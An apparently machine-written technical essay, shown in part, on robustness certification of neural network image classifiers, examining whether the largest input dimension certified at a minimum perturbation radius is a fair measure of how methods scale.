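# Measuring how far robustness certification scales by the largest input dimension certified at a given perturbation radius

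## What does it mean to certify a classifier, and why is scale a problem?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Robustness certification, also known as robustness verification, aims to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every version of a given example altered by no more than a set amount. Most work in the field concerns neural networks that classify images. Dozens of methods exist, and they differ enormously in the size of problem they can handle. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey whose later revisions cover work up to August 2022, compared them by naming, for each kind of method, the dataset with the largest inputs on which anyone had shown it to work at or above a minimum size of alteration. We call this way of ranking methods the largest-dataset criterion.

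Proof is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by a small, carefully chosen amount to make the classifier get them wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Chen and Liu (2022) describe many defences that looked successful but later failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Testing a classifier with known attacks therefore cannot rule out that a better attack would succeed. A certificate covers every alteration within the limit, including those that no attacker has thought of yet.

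### The formal problem

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, where the input dimension d is the height times the width times the number of colour channels. Researchers usually scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. We write x₀ for the original image and x for an altered version. Most papers measure the size of the alteration with one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If an attacker raises one number by 0.03 and lowers another by 0.04, the alteration measures 0.04 in ℓ∞, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.07 in ℓ1.

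The perturbation radius ε is the largest alteration allowed. All inputs within that distance of x₀ form the ℓp ball of radius ε, where p stands for 1, 2 or ∞:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε }

With only two inputs, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ1 ball a diamond.

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Let f(x)ᵧ be the score of the true class y at input x, and f(x)ₖ the score of some other class k. The margin of y over k is the difference between them, and certification comes down to the smallest value that this margin takes anywhere in the ball:

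M(y, k) = min over x in B(x₀, ε) of f(x)ᵧ − f(x)ₖ

If M(y, k) is positive for every other class k, no allowed alteration can make a wrong class score higher than the right one, and the example is certifiably robust at radius ε. Li and colleagues state the problem this way, and this is still the standard form. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also reduces certification to the sign of the same minimum.

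### A network with two inputs

A made-up network, small enough to check by hand, makes the definition concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score of class A is h₁ and the score of class B is h₂ + 0.2, so the margin of A over B is h₁ − h₂ − 0.2. At the example (0.5, 0.3), the neurons h₁ and h₂ equal 0.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.4 and the network correctly predicts A.

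If each input can move by up to 0.15, an ℓ∞ radius of ε = 0.15, then x₁ ranges from 0.35 to 0.65 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.45. When x₁ is at least as large as x₂, both neurons pass their values through and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.2. Its smallest value is 0.1, at x₂ = 0.15. When x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.2, which stays above 0.5. The smallest margin over the square is therefore 0.1, which is positive, so the answer A is certified.

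The proof is impossible at a radius of 0.25, because the input (0.5, 0.05) lies within the square and scores 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B. That input is an adversarial example. The true limit is ε = 0.2, where the smallest margin reaches zero.

This calculation worked because a person can list the cases. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs less computation because it tracks only the range of each neuron. At ε = 0.15, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination of those ranges gives a margin of 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2, so IBP cannot certify the example, although the example is robust. That combination cannot occur, because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.35 and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 0.65. On the toy network, IBP certifies only up to a radius of 0.1, half the true radius.

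### What a certificate promises

The gap between 0.1 and 0.2 reflects tightness, which is how close the certified radius or margin comes to the true one. Tightness also separates complete from incomplete verification. A complete method fails to certify an input only when an adversarial example exists. An incomplete method, such as IBP, usually computes a lower bound on the smallest margin. When that bound is negative, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

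Certificates are also either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate always holds, provided the arithmetic is exact. Li and colleagues report that two research groups found complete verifiers whose conclusions could fail because computers round numbers. A probabilistic certificate relies on random sampling, so it may be wrong with a small probability fixed in advance, often 0.1%.

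Certification applies to one example at a time, so to grade a classifier, researchers run a certification method over a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust at the stated radius. They usually also report clean accuracy, the share classified correctly when the inputs are unaltered. Accuracy under a strong attack is an upper bound on certified accuracy, because no sound deterministic method can certify an example that an attack has made the network misclassify.

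Ordinary networks tend to have low certified accuracy, so many researchers change the network as well as the certification method. Certified training makes a network easier for a particular method to certify. Instead of minimising the error on each example, as standard training does, it minimises an upper bound on the worst error anywhere in the ball, which an incomplete method computes at each step. Kaulen and colleagues note that the most successful versions rely on IBP, even though its bounds are loose. Li and colleagues mention a conjecture that tighter bounds make the training loss less smooth, though they add that theory does not yet fully explain the observation. Certified training generally lowers clean accuracy.

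### What the methods compute

Solvers and branch-and-bound methods compute the exact answer. A solver receives the network as a set of logical or linear constraints, with each ReLU written as a choice between two cases. Either its input is negative and its output is zero, or its input is not negative and its output equals its input. General-purpose solvers may have to try both cases for every neuron. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, postpones the choice. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as keeping a value for every variable even when some constraints are violated, repairing one violated ReLU at a time, and splitting the problem in two when repair is not enough. Branch and bound starts from an incomplete bound that takes little compute. If that bound is inconclusive, the method picks a ReLU, treats its two states as separate problems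 and bounds each again. On the toy network at ε = 0.15, one split on h₂ certifies the example, because the margin is at least 0.1 with h₂ switched on and at least 0.3 with it switched off.

Linear relaxations avoid the splitting. When a ReLU's input ẑ may be negative or positive, they replace its bent graph with a region that has straight edges and contains the graph. If ẑ lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the tightest such region for a single neuron is a triangle whose upper edge is the line u(ẑ − l)/(u − l). Applied to h₂ in the toy network, the triangle gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the margin, which is positive and therefore enough to certify. IBP gives −0.2, and the exact margin is 0.1. A solver can handle the resulting linear program, or a method can pass simplified linear bounds from layer to layer, as the widely used CROWN does. Multi-neuron relaxations tighten the region further by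 treating several neurons together.

IBP is the simplest member of this family. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. A neuron's upper bound uses the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights, and its lower bound uses the reverse. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes IBP as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. It takes close to the same amount of computation as running the network itself.

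Semidefinite programming describes the same neurons with quadratic equations. A ReLU output z with input ẑ satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0. The method collects all pairwise products of neuron values in one large matrix, then drops the requirement that a single list of values generates the whole matrix, which is what makes the problem hard. The remaining problem is convex, so a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum. The bounds are quite tight but slow to compute. Li and colleagues say a network of about a thousand neurons takes several hours to a day, even with specialised software.

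Lipschitz methods bound how fast the scores can change. If the margin at x₀ is m and can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, then no alteration smaller than m/L can change the answer. A simple way to find L is to multiply the largest stretching factors of all the layers. On ordinary deep networks this product is usually far too large to be useful, so researchers penalise it during training or build networks from layers that cannot stretch distances. The toy network suits the method under the ℓ2 norm. Its first layer stretches every direction by the same factor, √2, and its output layer stretches by another √2, so L = 2. The certified radius is therefore 0.4/2 = 0.2, which is exact.

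Randomized smoothing replaces the original classifier with one that adds random noise to many copies of the input, has the original network classify each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class wins a large enough share of the vote, a nearby input must produce the same winner, because its noisy copies overlap heavily with the original input's. The method can't compute the vote share exactly, so it estimates the share from samples and attaches a confidence level, which makes the certificate probabilistic. Li and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image in their benchmark. The method needs only the network's predictions, but its guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the original network. It has succeeded mostly with ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, and its certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as the input dimension grows.

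### Why scale is hard

The number of cases an exact method may have to check doubles with every ReLU. Only one neuron needed splitting in the toy network, but a network with n ReLUs can force a solver into 2ⁿ sub-problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017). They tested their solver on 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the same growth for solvers that split each ReLU into two cases.

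Clever search can skip most of those cases, and Reluplex proved several properties of the aircraft networks. But no known search skips enough of them every time, and there is reason to doubt that one exists. Katz and colleagues argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies a given set of linear conditions while the network's output satisfies another, and the search for an adversarial example in an ℓ∞ ball has this form. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in all cases, and a fast algorithm for any one problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them. Certification means showing that no such input exists, and a fast exact method for deciding this would also determine when one does exist.

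Their argument translates a classic NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment makes at least one entry in every clause true. Let each variable be an input that is 0 or 1, and let 1 − x stand for the negation of x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

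1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum of these results over all n clauses can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

The original proof had gaps. Inputs to a network are real numbers, not just 0 and 1, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the step meant to handle this did not fully work. They also found that the argument for quick checking did not bound how many digits a solution might need. They repaired both parts and confirmed the result. For quick checking, they guess which of its two states each ReLU is in, rather than guessing the input. The difficulty lies in finding the right states, because the problem that remains is linear and standard algorithms solve it quickly. Sälzer and Lange also showed that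 the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Later work relates verification time to the input dimension, d. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. A network with l layers of at most w neurons can have on the order of w^((l−1)d) regions, and the simplest exact method checks them one at a time. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, no method can do essentially better in the worst case. Even for networks of fixed depth, the exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to d.

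Approximating the answer is hard too. Li and colleagues cite a proof that no fast method can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

These statements describe the worst case, and verification is easier in practice. Li and colleagues estimate that the best branch-and-bound tools can handle networks of up to about 100,000 neurons within minutes if the networks have undergone certified training, and about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers if they have not. The limit remains. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a set of 60 test problems that Konstantin Kaulen proposed because complete verification had become a bottleneck even for networks with certified training.

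Looser methods run on much larger networks but may prove nothing. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the basic choice in the field as one between exact methods, whose computation can grow exponentially with network size, and convex approximations, which are fast but loose. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of method on seven network designs for small colour photographs, training each design once against attacks and once with certified training. They used 100 test images, a limit of 60 seconds per image and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.

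When the smallest design, with 50 neurons, was trained against attacks, an exact solver certified 19% of the images and IBP certified none. The attack failed on 22% of the images, which is an upper bound on what any method could certify, so the solver came close to the maximum. When the largest design, with about 200,000 neurons, had certified training, both complete methods in the comparison certified nothing within the time limit, while IBP certified 28% against an upper bound of 31%. IBP is the loosest of the linear relaxations, and it succeeded because of the training. Across all seven designs, it certified 0% of the images when the networks were trained against attacks and between 25% and 38% when they had certified training. Certified training also lowered clean accuracy, which on the largest design was 46% with it and 66% without.

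A method can therefore run on a large network without certifying a meaningful share of inputs. IBP is fast enough for networks that classify full-sized photographs, but Li and colleagues report that its bounds at that size are trivial. The useful threshold is nontrivial certification, meaning that the method certifies more than a negligible fraction of test examples at the stated radius.

### Four image datasets

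Most published results use one of four collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Input dimension d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, in grey | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs in ten classes | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced colour photographs in 200 classes | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs in 1,000 classes | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |

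Input size increases unevenly across these datasets. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images, Tiny ImageNet images have exactly four times as many as CIFAR-10 images, and ImageNet images have a little over twelve times as many as Tiny ImageNet images. The ImageNet figure assumes that the original photographs, which come in many sizes, are resized and cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, as researchers commonly do.

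## Why let input dimension stand for scale?

Ranking methods by the largest dataset they can certify makes sense only if a larger input dimension usually means a larger verification problem. There are three reasons to expect this: datasets with larger inputs have usually come with larger networks, every certification method has an input dimension, and a high dimension can itself make certification harder. Each reason is partly right, but some problems are much harder or easier than their dimension suggests, and the measure loses most of its meaning for text.

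### Larger inputs and larger networks

In the 2020 version of their survey, Li and colleagues used the number of neurons in a typical network to indicate scale. They gave ranges for three image datasets and for ACAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. An ACAS network has only five inputs, which describe the relative positions and speeds of two aircraft.

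| Problem | Input dimension d | Neurons in a typical network (2020) | Neurons per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS | 5 | under 300 | under 60 |
| MNIST | 784 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.3 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 3.3 to 33 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.7 to 6.6 |

The ranges are order-of-magnitude estimates. (Katz and colleagues counted exactly 300 ReLUs in each ACAS network, so the first row is slightly low.) Both measures put the four problems in the same order, which is enough for a ranking, but the gaps between problems differ. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the inputs grow fourfold and the networks tenfold. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the networks grow tenfold again, but the inputs grow 49-fold.

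Network size grows with input dimension partly because most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of the image and have one neuron for each filter at each position. Sixteen filters applied at every pixel produce 16,384 neurons on a 32 × 32 image and 802,816 on a 224 × 224 image, with no new weights. Designers usually offset some of this growth by shrinking the image in the early layers, which helps explain why ImageNet networks have fewer neurons per input than CIFAR-10 networks. The rest of the link comes from the task, since telling a thousand kinds of object apart takes a larger network than telling ten digits apart.

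But researchers don't have to use a typical network. The largest design in the CIFAR-10 benchmark by Li and colleagues had about 4,000 times as many neurons as the smallest, whereas the typical ImageNet network is only about a hundred times the size of the typical MNIST network. A method could be said to "scale to CIFAR-10" based on a result for either the largest or the smallest design, so the name of a dataset indicates little about network size unless the paper used a network of the usual size for it.

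### Every method has an input dimension

Another weakness of neuron counts is that they are hard to compare across methods, because the methods in the survey accept different kinds of network. Complete verifiers mostly require feed-forward ReLU networks, methods that bound the curvature of the scores exclude ReLU networks, and some Lipschitz methods need specially built layers.

Neuron count hardly matters for randomized smoothing, which needs only the network's predictions. A researcher can use a network ten times larger without changing the certification procedure. Each prediction takes longer, but the statistics are the same. Smoothing would therefore rise in a ranking by neuron count simply because a researcher chose a larger network.

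The input dimension avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the certification method or the classifier. The ball around an example has d dimensions whether the classifier is a neural network, a decision tree or a vote over noisy copies of the input. When two methods certify ImageNet images at the same radius in the same norm, the balls are the same shape and size, even if the methods use very different networks.

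Input dimension is easy to report, but certifying inputs of the same dimension, even from the same dataset, can be harder for some methods than for others. For IBP, a larger input mainly means a larger first layer to compute. Randomized smoothing can add noise to more pixels with almost no extra computation, but the ℓ∞ radius it certifies shrinks as the dimension d grows. A solver that splits ReLUs may be more sensitive to the number of neurons than to the number of pixels.

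### How dimension adds difficulty of its own

Input dimension causes trouble most clearly in input splitting. Some verifiers divide the input region into smaller boxes and bound the network on each one, instead of splitting on the states of ReLUs. The bounds usually tighten as the boxes shrink, and the example is certified as robust once the bounds prove robustness on every box.

Splitting the input range lets IBP certify the two-input network from the first section at a radius of 0.15. There, x₁ lies between 0.35 and 0.65, x₂ is at least 0.15, and the IBP bound of −0.2 on the whole range was too loose. Suppose the range of x₁ is split into four strips of width 0.075. In the first strip x₁ is at most 0.425, so h₁ is at least 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.425 − 0.15 = 0.275. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.275 − 0.2 = 0.025. The other three strips give the same bound, so the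 four IBP runs together prove that the margin is positive over the whole range.

Cutting each of d inputs into m pieces produces mᵈ boxes. If m is 2, a network with five inputs needs 32 boxes, which a computer can check almost instantly. No amount of hardware could check the 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes needed for an MNIST image, a number with 237 digits, or the 2³⁰⁷² needed for a CIFAR-10 image, a number with 925 digits.

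A verifier does not have to cut every input. In the toy example, cuts across x₂ would have been useless, because the bound in the lowest slice would have stayed at −0.2. A good rule for choosing cuts can save a lot of work when a few inputs account for most of the looseness. But in an image, thousands of pixels usually contribute a little each, so cutting a handful leaves most of the looseness.

Exact methods that list the network's linear regions run into the same growth. Froese and colleagues describe the basic algorithm, which works through the layers in order. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along the hyperplane where the neuron's input changes sign. The algorithm records each resulting piece and the linear function the network computes on it. It then cuts each piece again along the boundaries of the second layer's neurons, and repeats this for each later layer.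 Finally, it solves a linear program on each piece.

The count depends on dimension because n hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of n. Two lines in a plane make at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Suppose that an ACAS network arranges its 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Fifty hyperplanes in five dimensions create at most 2,369,936 pieces, so six layers create at most about 10³⁸. If the network had 50 inputs or more, each layer could create 2⁵⁰ pieces, and the limit for six layers would be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. A low dimension therefore removes most of the possible cases. Once the dimension reaches the width of the layers, however, the sum stops growing. For a network with narrow layers, the step from MNIST to ImageNet adds nothing to this particular limit.

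### What the hardness results say about dimension

These counts describe simple algorithms and might not apply to better ones. Parameterised complexity is the study of whether an algorithm's running time can depend on one quantity, such as the dimension, only through a separate factor.

For a network whose description has size N = 10,000, an algorithm that needs 2ᵈ × N² steps would take about three billion when the input dimension d is 5, which is easy. One that needs Nᵈ steps would take 10²⁰. Both are exponential in d, but only the first remains practical for large networks with few inputs. Problems that have an algorithm of the first kind are called fixed-parameter tractable.

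Froese and colleagues proved that verification almost certainly has no fixed-parameter algorithm for the input dimension, so the exponent in the running time has to grow with the dimension. Their proof settled an open question from a 2025 learning theory conference. They studied a basic version of the problem, whether a network with a single output gives a positive value for some input. Even with one hidden layer, this problem is W[1]-hard in the dimension, which is the standard evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable. Each further layer moves the problem up at least one level in a hierarchy of classes that theorists believe to be increasingly hard.

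The proof turns a graph problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose nodes come in k colours contains one node of each colour such that every two of them share an edge. Under the assumption about 3-SAT from the first section, no algorithm for this problem does much better than trying all the combinations, so the exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to k.

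The network has one input for each colour. Every node receives a whole number as its code, and setting an input to a code selects that node. The network then adds up two kinds of term:

- For each colour, a term that reaches 1 when the input equals the code of a node of that colour.
- For each pair of colours, a term that reaches 1 when the sum of their two inputs equals the sum of the codes of two nodes that share an edge.

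The second kind needs care because a neuron in a network with one hidden layer can respond to the sum of two inputs, but there is no further layer in which to check both values at once. Froese and colleagues therefore take the codes from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If red nodes have the codes 1 and 2 and blue nodes have 4 and 8, a sum of 6 can only come from 2 and 4.

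With five colours there are five terms of the first kind and ten of the second, so the network's maximum is 15 if the graph contains the group and at most 14 if it does not. If a verifier could prove that the output never exceeds 14 in a running time whose exponent does not grow with d, it would also solve the graph puzzle too quickly. All the codes lie in a bounded range, so the argument still works when the inputs must stay inside a box, as they do in certification.

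Verification also remains hard in the worst case when the perturbation radius is small. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard for any input region that contains an open set, which includes every ball with a positive radius. The proof lets the input dimension d grow without bound, so it shows that verification is hard in general but not exactly how d affects the difficulty.

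How much the input dimension d adds to running time also depends on the property being checked. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs is fixed-parameter tractable in d. The running time has a factor of (d + 1)ᵈ, which is 7,776 when d is 5, and otherwise grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

The norm can matter just as much. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary ReLU network is hard in the same way as verification, but Froese and colleagues found an exception in input-convex networks, which have no negative weights after the first layer. For input dimension d, their method needs 2d linear programs when the change in the input is measured in the ℓ1 norm, or 1,568 for an MNIST image, but 2ᵈ in the ℓ∞ norm.

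These results support using input dimension as a measure of difficulty, but the same theory supports using depth equally well. The exponent in the limit on the number of linear regions is (l−1)d, the number of hidden layers times the input dimension. Froese and colleagues also proved that verification is NP-hard for networks with a single input if depth is unlimited.

The construction packs many choices into one number, so that 352, for example, stands for the choices 3, 5 and 2. The first hidden layer works out the leading digit, the next layer subtracts it and works out the second, and so on until the network has recovered all the choices. The remaining layers then check them. With d inputs instead of one, the network can unpack the digits in parallel in about 1/d as many layers. Inputs and layers are therefore partly interchangeable, and a criterion that records only the inputs misses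 half of the exponent.

The single-input example is less worrying in practice because it needs an input with as many digits as there are choices. A standard 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so a user with enough time could try them all. The results for higher dimensions are also about the worst case, and image classifiers aren't trained to find groups in graphs.

A certificate has to cover the whole perturbation ball, which extends in all d directions, including those that lead away from anything a camera would record. Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that high-dimensional data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. If real photographs vary in only a limited number of ways, that would help more with recognising them than with certifying them.

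### Problems that the dimension misjudges

ACAS is the standard example of a hard problem with few inputs. Halving each of its five input ranges once gives only 32 boxes, which is rarely fine enough. Safety requirements for aircraft cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, while an image certificate covers a small ball around one picture. Cutting each of the five ranges into 1,024 pieces gives 2⁵⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁵. How fine the boxes must be depends on how sharply the network's output changes and how large the region is, and input dimension measures neither. Li and colleagues found in 2020 that complete methods were practical for networks the size of those used for ACAS but slow for MNIST, so ranking by input dimension correctly places ACAS below MNIST but exaggerates the gap. MNIST has 157 times as many inputs, but its typical networks in 2020 were only about 3 to 30 times as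 large.

Two datasets can have the same input dimension but differ in other aspects of scale, which a ranking by dimension alone misses. For example, researchers sometimes shrink ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels to make certified training feasible. Each image then has 12,288 inputs, the same as in Tiny ImageNet, but the reduced dataset keeps all 1,000 classes, while Tiny ImageNet has 200. To certify one image, a method has to show that the true class scores higher than 999 others instead of 199. The network also has to separate five times as many classes, which tends to leave smaller margins that are easier for an attacker to overcome. Reduced ImageNet also has more training data, about 1.3 million images against 100,000, and certified training has to compute bounds for an image every time it uses it.

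Resizing can also raise the input dimension without making the problem harder. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with an 8 × 8 block of identical pixels, then copying the result into three colour channels, produces a 224 × 224 × 3 image. It has 150,528 inputs, the same number as an ImageNet photograph. An existing MNIST classifier can process this image if a step in front of it averages all the copies of each original pixel.

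If an attacker can change every copy by at most ε, the average also changes by at most ε. The attacker can change the average by any amount up to ε by changing every copy by that amount. The classifier therefore receives the same set of possible inputs as before, so the verification problem is unchanged even though the input dimension is 192 times as large. Certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm is identical at every radius, and IBP gives identical bounds because averaging leaves the lower and upper limits unchanged.

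Nobody would accept this as certification on ImageNet, and the largest-dataset criterion rules it out because it is defined by datasets rather than dimensions alone. To meet that criterion, a researcher has to certify photographs that other people also use, at the same size. That convention accounts for much of the usefulness attributed to input dimension.

### Transformations with one parameter

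Rotating an ImageNet photograph can change almost all of its 150,528 values, many of them by a lot. Measured in an ℓp norm, the change is far larger than a normal certificate covers. But the attacker chooses only the angle, so the possible images form a one-dimensional curve through the input space, whereas an ℓ∞ ball has 150,528 dimensions.

Attacks like this have little freedom but can still do serious damage. In *TSS* (2021), Li, Weber and colleagues reported that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. They adapted randomized smoothing to certify classifiers against such changes, applying a random transformation to each copy of the image before the vote instead of adding noise to every pixel.

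Some transformations suit this approach better than others. Two brightness changes in a row amount to one larger change, so a vote over random brightness levels overlaps neatly with the vote for a brighter image. On a pixel grid, rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating once by 30, because each rotation estimates new pixel values from their neighbours.

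A verifier cannot test every angle, because there are infinitely many. Li, Weber and colleagues sampled angles across the allowed range and computed a Lipschitz bound on how much the image could differ between neighbouring samples. They then used smoothing to cover the remaining differences.

With this method they certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. They describe it as the first method to achieve nontrivial certified robustness to such transformations on ImageNet. The figure is five years old and is useful here mainly as an illustration. It is as much an ImageNet result as any ℓ2 certificate, but it measures robustness to a very different kind of perturbation. For rotations, image size still affects the compute needed for each prediction and the difficulty of the classification task, but it no longer measures how much freedom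 the attacker has.

For ℓp perturbations, an attacker controls as many quantities as there are inputs, so the criterion can use either number. For rotations, changes in brightness and similar attacks, the two numbers differ. There is also no natural way to convert an angle of 30 degrees into steps of 1/255, so a minimum perturbation radius cannot put the two kinds of certificate on a common scale.

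### An experiment with enlarged digits

Comparing results across datasets changes the images, classes and networks as well as the number of pixels. Enlarging the images and keeping everything else the same would be a better test of dimension. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this one, though its main subject is ViTaX, a method that uses a verifier to explain individual classifications.

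A user gives ViTaX an image and a wrong class that would be especially harmful, such as a speed limit for a stop sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the wrong class's score. It then looks for the largest group of top-ranked pixels that an attacker could alter by up to ε without the wrong class overtaking the right one. It uses binary search to choose the group sizes and a verifier to check each group, so it needs only about log₂ d checks.

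To see how image size affects running time, Wang and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56 and 78 × 78. The three versions have 784, 3,136 and 6,084 inputs, and the middle one has slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained a separate fully connected network for each size, with the same hidden layers in each, and timed ViTaX with two verifiers. Approx-Star is incomplete but deterministic, and computes an outer estimate of all the outputs a network can produce. CP-Star comes from work on probabilistic robustness analysis.

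From the smallest images to the largest, the number of inputs grew by a factor of 7.8. The time with Approx-Star grew almost in proportion, by a factor of 7.5, from about 2 seconds to about 15. The time with CP-Star rose by less than half, from about 55 seconds to about 80.

The design keeps the digits, the ten classes and the number of hidden neurons the same. The slowdown therefore cannot come from a harder recognition task or from extra ReLUs, which makes this a more direct test of dimension than any comparison of MNIST with CIFAR-10.

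The times cover a whole search for an explanation, though, not a single certification, and the number of checks in that search grows with the image, from about 10 to about 13. Per check, the slowdown is roughly 5.7 times for Approx-Star and 1.1 times for CP-Star. The number of weights also rises almost as fast as the number of inputs, because each neuron in the first layer needs one weight for every pixel. Each network was trained separately and may be easier or harder to verify for reasons unrelated to size. In most checks, only some of the pixels can change, and the verifier compares the right class with one rival instead of nine. Wang and colleagues also give no perturbation radius for these runs, so readers cannot tell whether the task was equally demanding at each size.

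The choice of network also affects running time. The times at 28 × 28 match those that Wang and colleagues report elsewhere for a small MNIST model, which took 2.04 seconds with Approx-Star and 52.18 seconds with CP-Star. Their main MNIST model took 11.89 seconds at the same image size. Changing the network at a fixed dimension could therefore slow the search about as much as a sevenfold increase in pixels.

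Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. It used CP-Star on ordinary MNIST images to compare networks of different sizes from the same family. The largest had about 65 times as many weights and biases as the smallest, but the search took only 9% longer, averaging 63.74 seconds against 58.52. For this verifier, enlarging the image had more effect than enlarging the network. The comparison is rough, because the averages come from only ten images and the two experiments used different kinds of network, but it is some evidence that dimension can matter separately from network size.

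These times show nothing like the exponential growth of input splitting, as expected, because both verifiers are incomplete and neither splits the input region into boxes. The larger inputs may have loosened the bounds instead, but the experiment measured only time, so it cannot show how much certified accuracy would have remained at 78 × 78.

### Why pixel counts do not carry over to text

The input dimension is easy to define for images because people agree on what the inputs are. After resizing, every image in a dataset has the same number of pixels, each pixel value has a fixed range, and small changes to those values are meaningful, whereas text has none of these properties.

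Text is a sequence of words or word fragments, and its length varies from one example to the next. A language model converts each fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. One could define d as the number of fragments times the embedding length, but embedding length is a design choice, so d would depend on the network as well as the text. A short paragraph of 128 fragments, with 768 numbers for each, would have d = 98,304, which is between Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. A model with longer embeddings would give the same paragraph a higher d.

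Attackers also change text differently from images, by replacing, inserting or deleting words. A tiny change to an embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. A radius of 1/255 is one step of brightness for a pixel, but it has no fixed meaning for an embedding, because models use different scales. If an attacker may replace any of 20 words with one of five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ possible sentences, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. That number depends on the length of the sentence, the number of changes allowed and the choice of synonyms, but not on the length of the embeddings.

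## Why require a minimum radius, and does 1/255 mean the same in every norm?

Under the largest-dataset criterion, a dataset counts for a method only if someone has used the method to certify images from that dataset at a radius of at least 1/255. A minimum is necessary because a method that can run on a network can usually certify some tiny radius, however large the images are. But a radius of 1/255 is much harder to certify in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, the largest perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball of that radius have 388 times the Euclidean length of the largest in the ℓ2 ball.

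### Without a minimum, almost every method reaches ImageNet

Lipschitz methods certify a radius of m/L, where m is the smallest margin at the original photograph and L is the most the margin can fall per unit of distance. If the network classifies the photograph correctly, m is positive. L is finite for every ReLU network, because each layer of weights stretches distances by a finite factor and a ReLU never increases them. The radius is therefore greater than zero for every correctly classified photograph, whatever the input dimension.

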